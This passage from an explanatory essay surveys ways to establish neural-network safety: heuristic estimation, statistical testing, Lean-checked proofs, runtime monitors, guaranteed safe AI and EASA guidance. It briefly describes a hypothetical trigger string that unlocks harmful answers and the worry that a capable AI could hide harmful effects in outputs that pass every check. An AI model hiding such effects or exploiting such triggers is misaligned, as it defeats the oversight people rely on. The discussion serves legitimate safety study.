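In the example of the 1,000 small terms, one could assume that the terms are unrelated until somebody finds a connection between them, instead of assuming the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, studies arguments of this kind, which it calls heuristic arguments.

The earlier network y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) shows how such an argument works. If both inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, each unit is active half the time. If we assume the units are independent, we estimate that both are active a quarter of the time. But one unit's sum is always the negative of the other's, so they are never active together, and once we notice this we revise the estimate to zero. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can contain a step that later turns out to be false, because its conclusion is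 only the best estimate so far.

*Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a more specific goal that ARC adopted that year, which is to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights at least as well as one could by running it on random inputs. Random testing relies on untested inputs being like the tested ones. ARC wants to avoid that assumption because a network might behave well on every test and still fail disastrously in a rare situation.

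ARC's main result so far, from 2026, concerns networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate a network's average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve, without running the network. The method starts with the mean, the spread and other measures of the shape of the input distribution, and calculates how each layer changes them. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions were more accurate than random testing over a wide range of computing limits. Some matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, though they were often slower in practice because the researchers hadn't optimised the code.

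ARC's method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. If an event happens once in a million runs, 10,000 random tests will probably miss it. With about as much arithmetic as those tests require, the method could sometimes estimate such a probability with an error of less than 30 percent.

However, the method does not yet work on trained networks. Training creates connections between units, and the estimate can be badly wrong if it ignores the important ones. ARC hopes to supply the method with information about these connections and update that information as training proceeds. An ARC researcher, writing in a personal capacity, says the group does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

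The same researcher gives a reason to observe the training instead of just inspecting the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing more than running it would. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, inspecting them would not help, but someone who had observed the training might still know what they do.

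Replacing proofs with estimates could avoid some of the enormous computations that proofs need, but even a perfect estimator would need a definition of what to estimate, such as a "harmful answer". The plan requires a mathematical function that scores how good or bad an output or outcome is, and the researcher considers this the most neglected part of ARC's work.

### Turning the network into a program

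A more direct way to get parts would be to extract an ordinary program from the network, with readable functions that a person can write contracts for. Gross and colleagues mention work by Michaud and colleagues that does this automatically for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. The networks were tiny, with a two-dimensional internal state.

To transfer a proof about the extracted program to the network, one also has to bound the difference between their outputs. For example, someone who examined Bollig's second network might extract the program "return the larger input". It is easy to prove that this program never returns a number smaller than either input, but the network returns 9.994 for the inputs 10 and 10. Bounding the difference for inputs between 1 and 10 took a separate calculation with two cases. For a large network, that calculation could be as hard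 as verifying the network directly. The idealised networks of Wu and colleagues served as the extracted program, and for about half of the real networks the difference was too large for the proof to succeed.

Engineers can avoid this step by installing the program and discarding the network. Training would then be a way to discover the program, and only the program would need a proof. This is attractive when the program is short and does the job as well as the network. A program for detecting stop signs would have to spell out everything the network uses to recognise a sign, and might be as long and hard to follow as the weights. If it were readable, people could at least dispute its conditions one by one. But the networks that researchers have explained well enough for a compact proof find maxima or combine permutations, and a programmer could write a correct program for either task in a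 few lines without training a network.

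## Testing, checking outputs and proving the surrounding system

Many networks are too large to verify, and nobody knows how to replace them with readable programs. Engineers can still test such a network, check each answer before anyone uses it, or limit what the rest of the system lets the network do.

### Three divided by n

Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of the requests it receives. It handles one request correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent requests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this is almost exactly e^(−pn), which falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. So if p were larger than 3/n, the chance of n requests without a failure would be less than 5 percent. After such a run, statisticians say with 95 percent confidence that p is at most 3/n.

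A thousand trials without a failure give a limit of 0.3 percent on the failure rate, and a million give 3 in a million. A single failure in n trials raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The calculation doesn't depend on the network's size or design. It also doesn't need a formula for the right answer, as long as somebody can recognise a failure.

Testing becomes impractical when the acceptable failure rate is very low. For a system that runs continuously, failures are counted per hour instead of per trial, and the usual target for failures that could destroy an airliner is about one in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Ten thousand copies running day and night would need 34 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude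 that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at this level. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as engineers fix faults, need excessive testing too.

Combining two systems reduces the testing needed only if they fail independently. If each fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent systems would both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, and testing each one separately would take just 300,000 hours. But if one in a hundred of the first system's failures also affects the second, they fail together about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Butler and Finelli found the assumption of independence problematic even for programs written by separate teams. It is even less justified for two networks that learned from the same pictures, and measuring how often they fail together takes as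 much testing as showing that a single system is equally reliable.

Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise finds that one can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its strictest safety level, though another part recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

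### A statistical certificate for a language model

Many uses of networks can tolerate far more than one failure in a billion hours, and for these the same arithmetic can produce a useful certificate. A developer must first define a population of prompts precisely enough to draw from it at random. For example, combining 500 harmful requests with 40 ways of disguising them and 100 earlier conversations gives 2 million prompts. The developer then draws 1,000 of these at random, runs the model on them and judges its answers. If 12 answers are harmful, the failure rate over all 2 million prompts is at most about 1.9 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

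This is a guarantee about many prompts that nobody has tried. The prompts can differ completely in wording and length, whereas a local robustness proof covers only small changes to one input. The developer also doesn't need a formula for "harmful answer", because a person or another model can judge the 1,000 answers one at a time.

However, the judge's mistakes carry over into the result. If the judge misses a third of the harmful answers, the model actually gave about 18, not the 12 counted. The limit is also an average over the population. Twelve failures in 1,000 might be spread evenly across the 40 disguises, or they might all come from one, in which case the model fails on nearly half the prompts that use it.

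Even a very low failure rate can mean many failures when a system has many users. A million tests without a failure would put an upper limit of 3 in a million on the rate. A service that answers a billion requests a day could still give 3,000 harmful answers daily.

### Attackers do not draw at random

The rule of 3/n assumes that the trials are independent and that conditions stay the same. A million frames from a car's camera are not a million independent trials if they all come from ten sunny afternoons. If the engineers retrain the network or the manufacturer changes the camera, the old trials no longer count without an argument that the change makes no difference.

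An attacker deliberately breaks the second assumption. Suppose a language model refuses every harmful request unless the request ends with a particular string of 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a random string matches it with a probability of about 1 in 10⁹⁴, so random testing would never find it. The measured failure rate would be zero, and the true rate practically zero. But an attacker who finds the string by systematic search can use it every time and can publish it.

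Developers can partly deal with this by redefining a trial. If one trial is a day's work by a skilled attacker, and 30 such attackers fail, then at most about 9.5 percent of similar attackers would succeed in a day. This limit applies only to attackers with the same skill and tools, and next year's attackers may have better tools. Randomized smoothing avoids the problem within its limited range because the defender, not the attacker, draws the random noise.

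### Checking the answer instead of the network

For some tasks, nobody needs to know how often the network fails, because each failure is easy to detect. If a network outputs 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, one multiplication shows whether they are correct. Finding the factors of a large number can take a very long time, but checking them is quick, and the check works regardless of how they were found.

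Mathematical proofs written in Lean allow the same kind of check, because a small trusted program checks every step. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released ten results on open mathematical problems. According to the company's description, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the solutions at a cost equivalent to roughly $2,000 at OpenAI's prices. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean. Anyone with a computer can recheck the ten proofs, even though nobody has verified the model.

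A much larger release followed on 6 October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, and that they form 372 families of related results. Only about 42 percent of the main results have a formally checked Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. OpenAI has acknowledged that results without a Lean version may contain errors, and the independent mathematicians it consulted about the release have not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

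The formalised results deserve more trust than the unformalised ones, even though the same model produced both. A mathematician has to read every step of an unformalised proof, but with a formalised one she can let the program check the steps and concentrate on the statement of the theorem.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. Suppose someone wants to prove that the difference a − b is never negative for certain numbers a and b. If the formal version declares a, b and their difference to be natural numbers, Lean will accept a proof immediately, because its subtraction on natural numbers returns 0 whenever the true answer would be negative. The proof is correct, but it proves a different claim. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post, explains that the ten results of August left readers with twelve formal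 statements to compare with what OpenAI claimed. Comparing them is far less work than checking 249 pages of argument, but it takes someone who knows the subject.

### Programs that arrive with a proof

A network can also write a program together with a proof that the program meets a specification. For a program that sorts a list, the specification requires the output to be in order and to contain exactly the same items as the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returned an empty list would meet the specification.

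Once a proof checker accepts the proof, the engineer can install the program and no longer needs the network that wrote it. Unlike a program extracted from a trained network, this program only has to meet its specification and doesn't have to reproduce any network's behavior.

The guarantee covers only the properties in the specification. A sorting program might take slightly longer when the list contains a certain password, and so reveal the password to anyone who times it. Critics of formal guarantees for AI object that a very capable system could hide harmful effects in solutions that pass every check. An engineer who has thought of the timing trick can add a limit on running time, but there may be other tricks she has not thought of.

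A program's own behaviour is also much easier to specify than its effects on other systems. A proof can show that a program never writes outside its own memory, but proving that its messages never trigger an unknown fault in somebody else's server would require a description of that server, including the fault.

### Which answers a program can check

Output checking needs a test that a computer can apply to the answer and that covers what people care about. Only some of the tasks from earlier sections have such a test.

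| Network's output | What a program can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof of a theorem | Every step | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Program with a proof | Whether the program meets its specification | Effects outside the specification |
| Plan for loading an aircraft | The centre of gravity at every stage | Whether a better plan exists |
| Chess move with a complete forced checkmate | Every possible reply | Nothing, if the list of replies is complete |
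| Chess move alone | Whether the rules allow it | Whether it wins |
| "This picture shows a stop sign" | Whether the label is on the list of allowed labels | Whether there is a stop sign |
| Medical advice in ordinary language | Format and forbidden words | Whether the advice is right or harmful |

The two rows about chess show that whether an output can be checked depends on the form of the answer as well as the task. The user has to trust a network that only names a move, but if the network also lists a winning response to each of the opponent's replies, a simple program can check the list. For many positions the list would be too long to write down, so the user still has to trust the move.

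A program can't check the label "stop sign" in this way, whatever detail the network adds. The network could also output the sign's outline and the letters it found, but a program could confirm them only with a second detector. The check works best where people could already have written the test by hand, which excludes much of the work they use learned networks for.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used program-testing library, broadly supports using AI to write verified software but does not accept it as a substitute for work on the safety of AI systems themselves. He expects machine learning to outperform explicit software at the tasks it suits best, so people will keep using neural networks for them. He also doubts that AI will remain a tool whose answers somebody checks. A user can turn the tool into an agent with a loop of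 a few lines that queries it for the best action and passes each answer to a robot.

### A monitor between the network and the world

When a network's outputs are actions, a program called a runtime monitor can sometimes check each one just before it happens. For example, a network might choose the acceleration of a cart once per second as the cart moves along a track towards a wall. If the brakes can reduce the cart's speed by 2 metres per second every second, the cart needs v²/4 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second.

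The cart is 10 metres from the wall, travelling at 4 metres per second. The network outputs a command to speed up by 1 metre per second over the next second. The monitor calculates that the cart would then be 5.5 metres from the wall, travelling at 5 metres per second, and would need 6.25 metres to stop, so it rejects the command and brakes. If the command had been to keep the speed steady, the cart would have had 6 metres left and needed 4 to stop, so the monitor would have allowed it.

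The monitor accepts an action only if the cart can still stop before the wall afterwards, and it brakes otherwise. So if the cart can stop in time now, it can still do so one second later, and the same argument applies to every following second. This proves that the cart never hits the wall. The proof uses the monitor's few lines of code and the physics of braking, and it holds for any network, whatever its size.

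The vancomycin requirement could be enforced this way too. Before each dose, ordinary code could calculate the peak concentration and reduce the dose if the peak would be too high. In the earlier example, it would cut a proposed 400 milligrams to the permitted 300. This would work without verifying the network, but a proof about the network would still be useful because it would show in advance that the monitor would never need to intervene. This matters because a network whose doses the monitor constantly cut might leave patients with too little of the drug.

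The same idea appears in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann's defence of a proposal to use proofs for much more powerful AI systems. She describes the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simple, conservative one. The only check on the advanced controller is whether the conservative one could still bring the system back to safety, and this requires looking just a couple of time steps ahead.

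A monitor of this kind needs the quantities in its rule as inputs, such as the cart's distance to the wall. If a network estimates that distance from camera images, the proof again depends on an unverified network. For a chatbot, there is usually no equivalent of braking distance, so a monitor for harmful answers is itself a learned classifier, whose failure rate someone has to estimate by testing.

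### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend this kind of argument to highly capable and autonomous systems. Their framework has three parts:

- a world model, a mathematical description of the environment in which the system acts, which predicts what would follow from each of its outputs;
- a safety specification, which defines the outcomes that are acceptable;
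- a verifier, which checks that the system's outputs satisfy the specification according to the world model.

In the cart example, the world model is the formula for braking, the specification is that the cart never touches the wall, and the monitor's calculation serves as the verifier. The proofs about the taxiing aircraft and the vancomycin doses have the same three parts, but they verify the network in advance instead of checking each output.

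The guarantee doesn't have to be absolute, and Ammann distinguishes several strengths of proof. The strongest shows that something never happens, such as two subsystems operating at the same time. A weaker one limits a probability, for example by showing that a subsystem has at most a 1 percent chance of getting hotter than 15 °C. An even weaker one shows that a calculation would approach a correct limit if it ran for long enough, but not how close it is when somebody stops it.

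She also describes how to keep the proofs manageable by verifying the system for only a limited period. If nobody has verified it again by the end of that period, it shuts down or switches to a safe mode. A shorter period makes the proof easier, but the next proof has to be ready sooner.

Ammann expects other advantages. The public could debate a written safety specification, whereas developers often keep secret the instructions they give a model. Rival companies or countries could check one another's proofs without trusting each other. Developers could also use the same world model and specification for many AI systems, which would spread the cost of developing them.

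Most of these advantages have yet to be realized. By early 2025, ARIA, a British government research funder, was among those paying for work on the approach, but even supporters conceded that it had produced no compelling demonstrations. Ammann names passenger aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles as areas with current or near-future applications. The taxiing aircraft, the vancomycin doses and the cart are among the smaller problems the proposal is meant for, each with a world model that fits in a few equations.

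### A proof about a model of Mars

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay Ammann quotes at length, Andrew Dickson objects that such proofs concern symbols and not the world. His example is the lander that brought the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed, but no proof that the craft would land safely, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the software from running.

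The cart has the same weakness. Suppose the floor is wet and the brakes reduce the speed by only 1 metre per second every second. The monitor lets the cart keep its speed of 4 metres per second, which leaves it 6 metres from the wall. It now needs 8 metres to stop, so it hits the wall. The proof and the code are correct, but the braking formula was wrong for that floor.

Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that the model can be cautious instead of exact. The monitor could assume only that the brakes slow the cart by at least 1 metre per second every second. It would then reject the proposal to keep the speed steady and would brake at once, and the cart would stop at least 2 metres from the wall on either floor. Like the simplified models that many verifiers use, such a model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that can happen and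 possibly more.

This also answers Dickson's objection that a proof about the world would need detailed and complete data about its initial state. The proof needs only a range of possible values. If the cart's sensor can be wrong by half a metre, the monitor can treat a reading of 10 metres as 9.5.

This caution makes the cart brake earlier than it has to on a dry floor, though, and somebody must still know the worst case. On ice the brakes might slow the cart by only half a metre per second every second, and it would need 16 metres to stop. A limit low enough for ice would leave the cart hardly moving, and choosing it would still require knowledge of floors that no proof supplies. Hatfield-Dodds makes this objection more generally. He thinks the framework has not solved the problem but "moved it around a bit", because the developer now has to show that the world model matches the world closely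 enough. He would rather people spent their time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Moving the problem is an improvement for the cart. The assumption that the brakes slow it by at least 1 metre per second every second is short, and an engineer can test it on a wet floor. Nobody can do anything comparable with a million weights. Ammann makes the related point that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and this one at least makes them explicit.

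The argument gets weaker as the world model gets larger. In a paper, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesis machines should have to verify formally that the DNA is safe for people. Hatfield-Dodds replies that biologists don't know what much of the material in the human body does, and that the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A commenter on Ammann's post asks how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, which would be necessary to prove that an AI system will not exploit it. A model that covered everything people might do after reading a message would have to include almost anything, and a verifier that used it would block nearly every message.

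### What the monitor is for

Ammann recommends a second kind of monitor that compares what happens with what the world model predicts. If the cart slows less than predicted, the monitor can switch it to a lower speed for the rest of the day. Her example of a model that could benefit from such protection is the simulation in which Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot learned. The contact between ball and soft rubber was the hardest part to simulate, and the designers approximated it with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but nobody has proved a limit on the approximation's error.

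The guarantee holds only under a condition, and the monitor checks that condition. Another commenter therefore goes too far in writing that planning for monitors, though an excellent idea, would be entirely pointless if one believed that there was a guarantee. But the commenter is right that the word "guaranteed" suggests more than a result of this form can deliver. A monitor may also detect too late that the condition does not hold. The cart's monitor detects the wet floor only when the cart brakes, and by then there may not be enough room to stop.

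Dickson describes the proposal's advocates as believing in proofs that "effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%". Martínez Suñé, defending the proposal, replies that it does not rely on a rate of zero and that the specification may include probabilities of harm. This correction is fair, and Ammann's list of weaker proofs supports it. But the objection about the world model still applies, because a proof that the chance of a collision is at most 1 in 1,000 depends on the braking formula just as much as a proof that a collision is impossible does.

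### Designing for proof

Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that engineers can write their own programs so that proofs are possible, rather than having to verify whatever systems already exist. They then don't need a verifier that works on every program. He wants to take the same approach to hardware and other physical systems.

The idea has a long history in aviation. In *Design for Validation*, a NASA paper on computers in life-critical uses such as airliners, Johnson and Butler argue that formal verification is feasible only if engineers design the system for it. They also recommend using few interacting components and keeping the interactions simple when something fails. A cart with a small monitor between the network and the motor follows this advice. Certified training applies a little of it to the network itself.

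Omohundro mainly hopes to protect infrastructure this way. He wants software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secrets, so that even an attacker with a powerful AI couldn't break in. This aim is more modest than proving that the AI will behave well, and more plausible, because programs and circuits already have precise specifications. Secure infrastructure wouldn't prevent harm that an AI does by permitted means, such as persuading somebody.

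Both Omohundro and Ammann expect AI to do much of the work. Writing formal proofs by hand is slow, which was always a large part of the case against them. OpenAI's releases of 2026 are good evidence that writing proofs is becoming much less laborious, but not that AI can write accurate world models, because proving a theorem about numbers doesn't require a model of the physical world. Hatfield-Dodds's objection therefore stands, and it may become more important as proofs get easier to write.

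### What European aviation guidance accepts

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has had to decide how much weight to give these methods as evidence. In March 2024 it published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which guides companies that want approval for learned systems. The paper covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them under human oversight. EASA does not accept networks that keep learning in service.

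One of its objectives asks companies for limits on how much worse a network could perform in operation than in development. Statistical learning theory offers a formula for such limits:

gap < √((d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n).

Here n is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. The VC dimension d measures how flexible the type of network is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that networks of that type can label in every possible way using two labels. If d is 100,000, n is a million and δ is 5 percent, the limit on the gap is 55 percentage points, which is useless. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 12 billion examples. EASA notes that such limits are often too large for neural networks unless the company has an unreasonable amount of data.

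It allows companies to use a separate test set instead. With 10,000 independent test examples, a standard formula bounds the gap at 1.2 percentage points, whatever the size of the network. Like the rule of 3/n, this bound holds only if the test examples resemble what the aircraft will meet.

EASA discusses formal methods under another objective, which is for companies to verify that a network is robust in adverse conditions. The main evidence is a set of test cases, including conditions such as snow and fog for a camera, inputs outside the expected range and inputs chosen to mislead the network. EASA calls formal methods a promising way to meet this objective but says that in current research they appear to be limited to "local evaluations". It suggests using them to find misleading inputs for adversarial training. A verifier used this way is useful mainly for the counterexamples it finds,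 and the company doesn't need a proof.

EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace had already tried the methods on a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. They used formal methods, supported by statistical ones, to assess whether the network's estimates were stable and robust and whether it behaved as intended. *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023), EASA's summary of the work, concludes that the tools need further development before they can handle larger networks and more inputs.

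In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of its guidance for comment. EASA says it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. Binding rules will take longer. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025 and that comments closed in March 2026. As of September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to the comments or published a second proposal, which will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.
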